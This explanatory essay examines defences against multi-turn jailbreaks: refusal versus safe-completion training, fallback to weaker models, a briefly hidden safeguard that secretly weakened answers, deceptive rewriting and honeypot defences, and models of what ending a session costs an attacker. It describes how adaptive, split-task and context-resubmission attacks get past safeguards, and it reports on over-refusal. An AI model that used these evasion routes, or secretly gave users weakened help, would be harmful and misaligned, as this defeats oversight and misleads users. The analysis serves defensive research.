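OpenAI used to train its ChatGPT models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this approach was brittle. They gave o3, a model trained this way, two versions of a question about setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but o3 refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious and answered the other in full.

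Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed a training method that judges the reply instead of the user's intent. They call it safe-completion training, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to consult a written safety policy and then pick one of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, the model writes replies and receives a reward for each one:

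r = h × s

Here s is a safety score from 0 (a severe violation of the policy) to 1 (full compliance), and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or explaining a refusal well. Some invented scores for turn eight show the effect of multiplying the two:

| Reply at turn eight | h | s | Reward |
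|---|---|---|---|
| The full script | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General advice on rehearsing a recovery | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| More specific advice with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The script gets no reward, however helpful it is, and the bare refusal gets little, even if it is completely safe. But a partial answer can still reveal something harmful, and the method can even give such an answer a higher reward than a harmless one, as the last row shows.

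OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match, and now judges a reply by whether it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not a usable guide. If a user states a harmful aim outright, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. This approach suits turn eight because the provider only has to decide how much detail would be safe for either an administrator or an attacker to have, without working out which one the user is.

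Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, with another model grading the replies. They compared GPT-5 with o3, and two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. GPT-5's replies were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The smaller models provide better evidence of the training's effect, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. In the smaller models, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous prompts and left it about the same on the rest, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity.

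Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared replies to 2,000 prompts:

| Comparison | Replies rated safe | Share of comparisons in which reviewers found the reply more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

Safe-completion training also seems to make the remaining mistakes less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the researchers graded each reply separately, so these results don't measure what a user could obtain over a whole conversation.

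Later research has tried to make refusals more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that adds explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### Falling back to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave the model classifiers that pass certain requests to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time. Anthropic argued in its launch announcement that an answer from Opus is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In the Claude apps, the process for Fable 5 and its successors, Fable 5.1 and 5.2, has five steps:

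1. Classifiers check everything the model reads.
2. If they flag the request, they block Fable's reply, either before it starts or partway through.
3. The app runs the same request on an Opus model in the same conversation.
4. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it.
5. The model picker, the menu for choosing a model, stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

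Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, describes how the first step worked for cybersecurity at launch. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screened all traffic and passed anything suspicious to a separate language model. This second model considered the probe's result when deciding whether to block the conversation.

If the Opus model's own safeguards also block the request, the user has to edit the message and try again. Users who would rather reword a question than continue a difficult task with a weaker model may prefer to turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses instead.

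Developers who use the API get a refusal by default and have to set up fallback themselves. If a block interrupts a reply the user is already receiving, the weaker model can continue from the text written so far. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text after a refusal, but the user may already have read it.

The destination of a flagged request depends on its topic and on the model that received it. By late 2026, the rules were as follows:

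| Topic | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Advanced biology and chemistry | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Developing frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The last row concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a competing model on the output of another company's model. In June, Anthropic planned to pass suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. It now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, probably because a weaker model's reasoning would also be worth copying. Developers can trigger this block by accident, for example by asking the model to fill in a field labelled "reasoning". Anthropic advises them to change the prompt, since the request won't be passed to another model. The block refuses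 the request but leaves the session open.

### How weak does the weaker model have to be?

Fallback withholds only what the stronger model can do and the weaker one can't. Anthropic measured this gap with ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, averaged 10.75 out of 16 points per flaw, and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable's classifiers triggered consistently on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would give an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8.

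A user can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 gives, and any help that Fable gives before a classifier intervenes. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic weighted the classifiers' training data towards long agent tasks, where it saw the greatest danger of widespread abuse.

The script at turn eight is a hard case for fallback because it is short and not especially advanced. In one of Anthropic's tests of resistance to jailbreaks, some tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. If Opus 4.8 can write the script too, switching to it protects nobody unless it refuses or its own classifiers block the request. Fallback is more useful when only the newest models have the dangerous ability, as may be the case for some advanced biological research.

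Anthropic chooses a fallback model that is less capable in the risky area. It says Opus 5 doesn't need a fallback for biology because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable's and made Opus 5 its fallback. For offensive cybersecurity, even Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8. As models improve, a provider that relies on fallback has to keep an older model running for the topics where its newer ones have become too capable.

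A wrongly flagged user at least gets an answer, which may make a provider more willing to accept false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "deliberately more conservative" at Fable 5's launch and expected some legitimate scientific and security work to go to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned after a suspension that summer, its new classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. By September Anthropic was promising fewer interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said the interventions were partly why his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

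### The limit that users could not see

In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic listed three topics that would trigger a fallback: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. It promised to inform users whenever this happened. But the system card, published on the same day, described a fourth safeguard, the hidden limit on requests about developing frontier language models.

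The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), published the day after the launch, quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The original listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, and fine-tuning, which here means retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

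Anthropic's reasons for restricting this work were separate from its reasons for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic expected the developers it was most worried about to ignore those terms.

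Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a later statement explaining the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic thought it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that automated jailbreaks often improve by trial and error. An attacker who is notified that a safeguard has stepped in knows the attempt failed, while a slightly worse answer is much harder to interpret.

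Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected hostile reactions to the policy from several well-known figures in AI. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

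The essay argues against secrecy in more detail. Users' frequent complaints about Anthropic's visible safeguards had helped the company make its classifiers more precise. A hidden safeguard would lose that source of correction, because users can't report false positives they can't see, and Anthropic could widen its scope without outsiders noticing. The essay also reports that AI safety researchers were reluctant to use Fable at all because they couldn't tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard. The safeguard was aimed at 0.03% of traffic, but it could in this way affect many people whose requests it never touched.

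Readers of the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would work. One argued that a well-resourced state would soon learn to recognise the degraded answers and treat them like refusals. Another replied that this might not be easy for someone who had never seen the model's full performance on such work. A third reader was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when the request was moved to Opus 4.8, after Anthropic had made the safeguard visible. This reader found the work to be of high quality and would not have noticed the switch without the notice. If ordinary users can't detect a switch to a weaker model, they would probably also miss a subtle reduction in quality.

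Anthropic announced the change to a visible fallback within about two days, calling its original choice "the wrong tradeoff". Developers using the API would also get a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

The reversal addressed the secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals altogether. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, defends the restriction as legitimate whether Anthropic's motive was safety or competition. It treats the secrecy as a serious mistake that the company quickly corrected.

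The revised system card also says that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard made the model fail repeatedly in its reasoning, and that Anthropic observed what it calls "apparent distress." Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase these signs. Still, the prototypes suggest that it can be hard to make a model slightly worse at one kind of task without causing other problems.

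### Rewritten replies and bait

Some researchers have designed defences that mislead attackers. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) focuses on automated multi-turn jailbreaks in which the attacker uses a second model, called a judge, to score how close each reply comes to the harmful goal, and uses these scores to plan the next message. D-Judge rewrites every reply so that the judge gives it a misleading score, usually too high. A check then confirms that the rewritten reply means the same as the original before the user sees it.

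The researchers tested D-Judge with GPT-4o on 159 harmful goals and five kinds of automated attack. The average attack success rate was 58.3% without a defence, 40.4% with the best conventional defence they tried, and 8.6% with D-Judge. Part of this reduction came from attacks that stopped early because the judge wrongly reported complete success. When the researchers made the most resistant attack continue regardless, its success rate rose from 17.0% to 30.8%, still well below the 73.0% it achieved without a defence.

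D-Judge was less effective with some other judges. When the attacker's judge was GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, D-Judge reduced the success rate of that same attack from 65.2% to 34.8%. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the defence is unlikely to work against attackers who don't depend on feedback from the target system.

D-Judge rewrites the replies to all users because it can't identify attackers. On MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness scored out of 10, the average fell from 8.99 to 8.34. A model scores the answers, so the drop may partly reflect D-Judge's effect on judges. Scores hardly changed on a test of following instructions that doesn't rely on such open-ended judgements. Rewriting would also add about four seconds to a 500-token reply, at the reported speed of 5.4 milliseconds per token (a word or part of a word) and an average of 1.5 rewrites per reply.

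Rewriting replies may also interfere with a provider's own classifiers. In one test, D-Judge changed the verdict of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, from safe to unsafe for 58.4% of replies. If the provider runs its classifiers on conversations that include the rewritten replies, they could flag an honest session as dangerous. The provider could avoid this by running them on the original replies, but it would then have to keep two versions of every conversation.

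*Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (Wu, Wang and Liao, 2025) adapts the honeypot, a decoy used in computer security to attract attackers and observe them, to conversations with a language model. A filter rewrites the main model's reply to remove anything a user could act on, while keeping it on topic. A second model adds a question that invites the user to reveal more about their plans. As the conversation continues, the system looks for evidence of harmful intent in the user's responses.

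Wu and colleagues report that their system stopped 98.05% of multi-turn jailbreaks against GPT-4o, compared with 19.96% for the model's own defences. Its replies also contained little usable detail, scoring 0.075 on a scale from 0 (purely general information) to 1 (usable instructions). But the test included no harmless conversations, so a system that refused every request would have scored 100%. We therefore can't infer from this result what would happen to the administrator.

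The bait could easily mislead the system about honest users. If the system asks an administrator what the script is for, the administrator may explain that it is for a recovery test, which would help everyone. But the system can also hint at a way around its own safeguards, and an honest user who follows the hint out of curiosity would look like an attacker. The provider could openly ask what the script is for and leave out the hint.

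*HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a system that delays its replies, makes them more ambiguous and eventually misdirects the user as its suspicion score rises. If the suspicion is wrong, someone who needs a clear answer gets a slow and confusing one without being told why.

### Is an open stop better than a secretly worse answer?

An open refusal or an ended session is usually better for the administrator than a secretly weakened script. The administrator then knows that the script is missing and can write it by hand, ask a colleague or use another model. A secretly weakened script might appear to work and then fail during the recovery test, or pass the test and fail during a real attack. That could do much more harm than losing a session, and the administrator would have no reason to blame the safeguard.

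Hiding denials also undermines Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for denying by default, which relies on people noticing when a system wrongly denies them something. The provider may then not hear about the honest users the system wrongly denies, or about the attackers it helps.

The best argument for a hidden safeguard is that it might affect far fewer honest people. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly affects ten times as many requests as a hidden one. The hidden safeguard then does less harm to honest users if each of its mistakes is less than ten times as harmful. If a refusal makes the administrator lose 20 minutes, a hidden mistake would have to make them lose 200 minutes for the total harm to be equal. A slightly worse essay might well do less harm than that, but a faulty recovery script could do far more. This comparison also leaves out the people who never trigger the safeguard but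 can no longer trust the answers they get.

The D-Judge results show that secrecy can hinder attackers. But D-Judge hides how the provider has changed the wording and tries to keep the content intact, so an honest user loses much less than with a deliberately weakened answer. The results are evidence for denying attackers accurate feedback, but they don't show that this requires giving anyone bad help.

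A provider can also disclose a stop without explaining exactly what caused it. Anthropic's refusals can include a broad category, such as cybersecurity, so the administrator learns what kind of problem the classifier detected but not which words triggered it. An attacker still learns that the attempt failed and, if the session remains open, can use that information at turn nine.

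## What does ending a session take from an attacker?

An open session gives an attacker context that makes the next request look ordinary, and feedback from each refusal. Ending the session removes the context from the model's input, but the attacker still gets feedback, because a closed session shows as clearly as a refusal that the last message failed.

### How much does context help?

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied a known attack that starts with harmless questions and builds on the model's own replies. They tested it on two small Llama 3 models, one ordinary and one with extra training against jailbreaks. In earlier tests, that training had cut the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%. An automated version of the multi-turn attack, with up to ten turns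 and ten chances to go back and rephrase, still succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened model and 64.2% against the ordinary one.

To find out why, the researchers took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful conversations. They gave the models the same reply with only the last question, then added earlier turns one at a time until the whole conversation was included. A small classifier, trained on the models' internal activity, estimated how much of the reply each model represented as harmful. That share tended to fall as the researchers included more turns.

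The sharpest fall usually came from adding one earlier turn. An attacker may therefore be able to rebuild the useful part of a conversation fairly quickly, though getting the model to write that one helpful reply could take several turns. The evidence comes from five conversations and two small models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their classifier may have picked up differences other than harmfulness.

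*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 dialogues of three to ten turns, with another model scoring each reply. When the attacker argued from false premises, safety scores fluctuated for the first three turns and fell clearly after the fourth. The paper shows this pattern only for that attack.

The people who wrote the dialogues steered them towards harm, so the later questions were probably worse in themselves, as well as having more context behind them. The results are therefore weak evidence that conversations become dangerous at turn five. The attack most like the ransomware example, a gradual move from a harmless topic to a harmful one, was also among the least effective against four of the stronger models.

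Context can help the defender too. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 considered the whole conversation and declined later requests because of what the earlier ones had already assembled. It also rejected attempts to "start fresh" partway through. 10a Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past safeguards like Fable 5's and failed. It found that the classifiers detected the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. With a model and classifiers like these, ending the session discards the evidence that made the latest request suspicious, unless the provider keeps a record of it elsewhere.

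### What does an attacker learn from a refusal?

*MT-JailBench* (2026), a test for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, breaks them down into a series of decisions, such as how to use the model's earlier replies, when to retry and when to change direction. An attacker needs to see the model's responses to make these decisions well. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) suggests how much this feedback matters against recent models. Across 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, almost all fixed disguises failed, and most successes came from attacks that adapted and tried again.

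Ending the session stops attackers from immediately using what they learned while the context is still in place, but they can use it in the next session. To make attackers learn the wrong thing, a provider would need something like D-Judge's misleading replies.

### An illustrative cost model

We can use invented numbers to estimate what the lost context is worth to an attacker. Suppose building context takes six turns, and each final request then works with probability 0.05, regardless of earlier attempts. The attacker needs 1/0.05 = 20 final requests on average.

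- **Refusals only.** The attacker builds the context once and keeps asking, which takes 6 + 20 = 26 turns.
- **Every failure ends the session.** Each of the 20 attempts needs six turns of context and one request, so the total is 20 × 7 = 140 turns.
- **Every failure ends the session, but the user can edit an earlier message and branch.** The attacker goes back to the end of turn six after each failure, and the total returns to 26.

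More generally, if context takes c turns and each request works with probability p, an attacker needs an average of c + 1/p turns when the model refuses and (c + 1)/p when it ends the session. Endings therefore add c turns for every failure, or 6 × 19 = 114 turns here. In Anthropic's apps, branching makes an ending bearable for the administrator, but it also saves the attacker all of these extra turns, so the ending does the attacker almost no harm.

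The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the model | Expected turns, refusals only | Expected turns, every failure ends the session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 140 |
| Context takes one turn | 21 | 40 |
| Each request works half the time | 8 | 14 |
| Each request works once in 1,000 times | 1,006 | 7,000 |
| Each refusal halves the chance of success for the rest of the session | About 104 | 140 |

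In the last row, each refusal makes the model more likely to refuse again, as Anthropic's reviewers observed with Mythos 5. The attacker's best strategy is then to abandon each session after three failures, so ending it after one adds only about a third to the attacker's effort.

The attacker may also skip the context altogether. If a request without any context works 1% of the time, sending single messages takes 100 turns on average. That is fewer than the 140 turns needed with context under the rule, so the rule would push the attacker towards single messages and raise the average number of turns from 26 to 100.

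Counting turns also exaggerates the burden on an automated attacker. At a minute per turn, a person would need two hours and 20 minutes for 140 turns. A program that takes ten seconds per turn would need about 23 minutes. If it ran 20 sessions in parallel, it would have a 64% chance of at least one success in the time seven turns take. Ending a session leaves the account open, so the attacker might not need a second one.

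The cost in money is also small. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each message has 100 tokens and each reply 400, and the attacker pays full price, the 140 turns cost about $5. Continuing in one open session costs about $3, because the model has to reread every failed attempt. Branching costs about $1.20, because each branch omits the earlier failed attempts.

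### When the context survives the session

In this model, the attacker has to rebuild the context turn by turn. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that putting a whole earlier conversation into a single message had nearly the same effect inside the language models, and the jailbreak generally still worked. They didn't consider this a practical attack, because the attacker would have to write the language model's replies. An attacker whose session has just ended already has those replies. If the provider's classifiers don't catch the old text when the attacker resubmits it, each new attempt takes one turn instead of seven, and the expected total is 26 turns again.

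Memory features raise a similar problem. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that spread a jailbreak over more than 50 sessions, with one harmless-looking fragment in each. Anything that persists between sessions without recording the source of its contents can collect the fragments. Ending one session might then block only one fragment and leave the rest in place.

Some attackers don't need the model to remember anything. *Magnet* (2026) examines misuse in which a person splits a harmful project into separate tasks, gives each its own session and combines the results. Trajectory Labs, another firm that tested Claude's safeguards, tried this in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1. In one case, the testers split up an attack on a well-known flaw. Fable wrote some of the components in fresh conversations, where they were presented as ordinary development tasks, and a weaker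 model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Each conversation looked harmless, so a rule for ending suspicious sessions would rarely have applied.

### Anthropic's 400-turn test

Anthropic has tested its models against an attacker that loses almost nothing by restarting. According to Anthropic's report on Fable 5, the attacker was an automated agent built on a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without the usual safety limits. It had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short hacking task, and could rewind or restart the conversation whenever it was blocked. It succeeded on 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

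In September, Anthropic added seven tasks to the test, dropped two old ones, and repeated it with eight runs per model. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

The attacker could rewind throughout, so closing sessions played no part in the fall from 57% to 5%. That is good evidence that better safeguards can do a great deal while sessions stay open. The test doesn't tell us how much an ending without branching would add, but the cost model gives a rough idea. This table shows the chance of at least one success within 400 turns, again with six turns of context:

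| Chance that each final request works | Refusals only, or endings with branching | Endings without branching |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 98% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 33% | 6% |

At 5%, the attacker almost always wins under either rule. Ending sessions makes a large difference only once the safeguards have made each attempt unlikely to succeed, so it can't make up for a weak classifier.

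Anthropic also ran a bug bounty that paid people for finding jailbreaks but didn't let them rewind after a block. In the public part, participants attacked Opus 4.8, which had safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single task. Anthropic lists the lack of rewinding as a reason for caution about this result. Participants also had no API access and couldn't automate their attacks extensively, so we can't say how much of the difficulty came from being unable to rewind.

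### What would make a restart expensive?

Ending a session hinders an attacker more if the provider keeps a record of it. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. When enough suspicious requests collect in one group, a language model reviews them together. The researchers hid attacks, each split across several accounts, in 100 times as much harmless traffic. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing at least one request in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A monitor that examined one conversation at a time caught 55% of the attacks at the same rate of wrongful refusals.

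The results from human testing are more relevant to restarts. Over two months, six testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. The testers kept reusing variants of the same attack, even after changing user IDs, so the monitor had several similar examples to compare.

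Records of this kind could make ending sessions more useful, because an attacker who has to rebuild the context 20 times produces 20 similar openings instead of the single opening of an uninterrupted session. But the attacker can vary the openings. Brown and colleagues' testers found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could split an attack between groups and delay its review, so the researchers revised the monitor. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar record cut the success of two automated attacks from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but that attackers could adapt to evade it.

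These defences require the provider to keep users' conversations for a while. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said the data would help it detect attacks spread across many requests and identify false positives.

A provider can also lock an account after a set number of failures. In the cost model, a limit of five failures gives the attacker a 23% chance of success per account, so an attacker would need between four and five accounts on average. These figures are the same whether or not each failure ends the session.

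Account-level action has worked in practice. In 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets and split the operation into innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, and banned the accounts. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) takes this as evidence that such measures are feasible, but warns that a determined attacker could switch between accounts. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make new accounts harder to get. Getting four or five verified identities could be a real obstacle for an attacker who can easily get that many free email addresses. The drawback is that honest users would have to pass the checks too.

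A provider can also make failed attempts cost money by charging for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for some requests that its Fable classifiers block before the model has written anything, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to biology, distillation and the development of frontier language models, which Anthropic chose because these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. In other categories, including cybersecurity, a request blocked before any output is free, so neither the attacker nor the administrator would pay for such a block at turn eight. If a classifier interrupts a reply in any category, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written.

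The charge is probably too small to deter someone who makes only a few attempts. Under the earlier assumptions about length, and at Fable 5's launch input price, a block after six turns of context would cost about three cents, and 19 such blocks would cost about 60 cents. A search that needed 100,000 attempts would cost about $3,100, which fits Anthropic's stated aim of disrupting coordinated attacks.

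A safeguard with a low false positive rate can still block legitimate users. Anthropic designed the biology safeguard to block a large fraction of requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses, including some in drug design. If it blocks a drug researcher's request, it may be working as intended, in which case Anthropic would not count the block as a false positive, even though it hinders the researcher.

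### If a restart is free, does delay matter?

Ending a session may only delay an attacker, who can open a new chat within seconds and needs at most an afternoon for 140 turns. The usual argument for ending it anyway is that the delay gives the provider time to notice. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak (one that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks of a given kind). It aims to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly" that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

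Whether this reply succeeds depends on how fast each side works. Suppose the first blocked request triggers a review, and the provider suspends the account an hour after the attack began. The table uses the original cost model and excludes branching:

| Attacker | Chance of success within the hour, refusals only | Chance of success within the hour, every failure ends the session |
|---|---|---|
| A person, one minute per turn | 94% | 34% |
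| A program, ten seconds per turn | Almost 100% | 93% |

Ending sessions delays an attacker working by hand enough that even a slow review has a good chance of stopping them. A slow review has very little chance of stopping a program, because the provider would have to react within minutes, which in practice requires automatic monitoring. The delay achieves almost nothing if nobody acts on the alarms.

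Delay also protects better against some harms than others. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, the institute could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious agent task, but not reliably through a long one. A provider that notices such an effort can update its classifiers before the method spreads. In the ransomware example, the attacker needs the script only once, so the provider has to act before the first success.

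## How can a system decide at which turn to stop?

A provider that ends sessions to block multi-turn jailbreaks has to do so before the model gives the harmful reply, but ending them too early cuts off people who would never have asked for anything harmful. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) say the right time to stop is the closure turn, the first turn at which the model's reply would complete what a capable person needs to carry out the harmful plan. A harmless conversation has no closure turn, so stopping it at any point is a mistake.

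Closure depends on the model's reply as well as the user's messages. In the ransomware example, turn eight is the closure turn if the model has drafted the script, but not if it has drafted general advice about rehearsing a recovery. A monitor that reads only the user's messages can't tell these cases apart, so it must stop both or allow both. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor should read the draft reply before the user does.

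Existing monitors often get the timing wrong. In one of Shen and colleagues' test conversations, the user asks how to secure cryptocurrency payments, then how to stop someone from replaying an old transaction, and finally how to build these features into a phishing site. One monitor stopped the conversation at turn two, where the word "phishing" first appeared, and two others failed to stop it at turn three, when the user asked about the phishing site. All three also raised false alarms in a harmless conversation about the sociology of drug trafficking, each at a different turn.

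*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, recommends that monitors report the earliest point at which the harmful objective is identifiable. That point may come before the session closes. If a monitor detects a ransomware plan at turn six, the provider has time to ask a question or have someone review the conversation before anything dangerous reaches the user.

### The stopping rule in Conf-Guard

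*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a rule for ending conversations, with a mathematical guarantee about the share of attacks it will stop. The system computes a score at every turn, and a low score means danger. In the simplest version, a classifier estimates the probability that the latest reply is a jailbreak, and the score is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 90% gives a score of about 0.1, 10% gives 2.3 and 1% gives 4.6.

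At each turn, the rule works as follows:

1. The model drafts a reply, which the user can't see yet.
2. The system computes the score from the conversation so far, including the draft.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the system shows the reply and the conversation continues.
4. If the score is at or below the threshold, the system withholds the reply and ends the conversation.

If turn eight triggers the rule, the user keeps the first seven replies but never sees the eighth. Scoring the user's message before the model drafts a reply takes less compute, but the system then can't use the reply as evidence.

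A single low score is enough to end the conversation, so a run of harmless turns can't make up for a dangerous one. If the system averaged risk over the whole conversation instead, seven turns with a risk of 0.1 and an eighth with a risk of 0.9 would average only 0.2. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that found such averages insufficient by construction, and proposes several separate checks, any of which can block a reply. But when one score can end the conversation, a long harmless conversation has more chances to trigger the rule by accident.

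Zhang and colleagues add a second score that measures how unusual a reply is, based on its distance in meaning from the five nearest replies in a collection of harmless ones. The system can stop based on the sum of the two scores, when either score crosses its threshold, or only when both do. If both must cross, an attack escapes when either score misses it, so each needs a stricter threshold. To stop 95% of attacks together, each has to stop 97.5% alone.

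### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, a developer collects attack conversations and labels the turn in each where the first forbidden reply appears. The rule stops an attack in time if the score falls to the threshold by that turn, so the developer needs only the lowest score up to and including that turn for each attack.

Suppose a developer has nine attack conversations whose lowest scores, in order, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.6 and 4.1. (The scores in this example are invented.) The developer chooses γ (gamma), the share of attacks that the rule should stop. With n attack conversations, Conf-Guard takes the lowest threshold that stops at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. For γ = 80%, this is 10 × 0.8 = 8 attacks, so the threshold is the eighth score, 2.6.

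Now suppose the ransomware conversation scores above 4.5 for six turns, 3.9 at turn seven and 2.3 at turn eight. The choice of γ determines what happens to it:

| γ | Attacks the rule must stop, out of nine | Threshold | Ransomware conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 2.0 | Continues, and the user gets the script |
| 80% | 8 | 2.6 | Ends at turn eight, before the script appears |
| 90% | 9 | 4.1 | Ends at turn seven, before the user asks for the script |
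| 95% | 9.5, which is impossible | Infinite | Ends before the first reply |

The formula uses n + 1 because the next attack counts as a tenth conversation. If it comes from the same source as the other nine, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. With γ = 80%, the rule stops the new conversation if its score takes one of the first eight places, which has a probability of 8/10. In general, the rule guarantees a probability of at least γ that a new attack conversation will end before the user sees a forbidden reply, so the attack success rate, the share of attack conversations in which at least one forbidden reply reaches the user, is at most 1 − γ.

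The classifier gave one attack in the example a very low score. To catch that attack and meet the 90% target, the system has to end every session to which the classifier assigns at least a 1.7% chance of a jailbreak, which may include many harmless sessions.

Nine attacks are too few for the 95% target. The developer would need at least 19, or at least 99 for a 99% target. Zhang and colleagues correctly say that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size, but if the set is too small, it holds only because the system never answers anyone.

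### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers only attacks, so it doesn't limit how many harmless conversations the rule ends. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a system can satisfy it by halting every conversation at turn 0. The calibration uses no harmless conversations, so how many of them the rule ends depends entirely on how well the score separates them from attacks. If the administrator sends the same eight messages as the attacker and the model drafts the same replies, the rule ends both sessions at the same turn.

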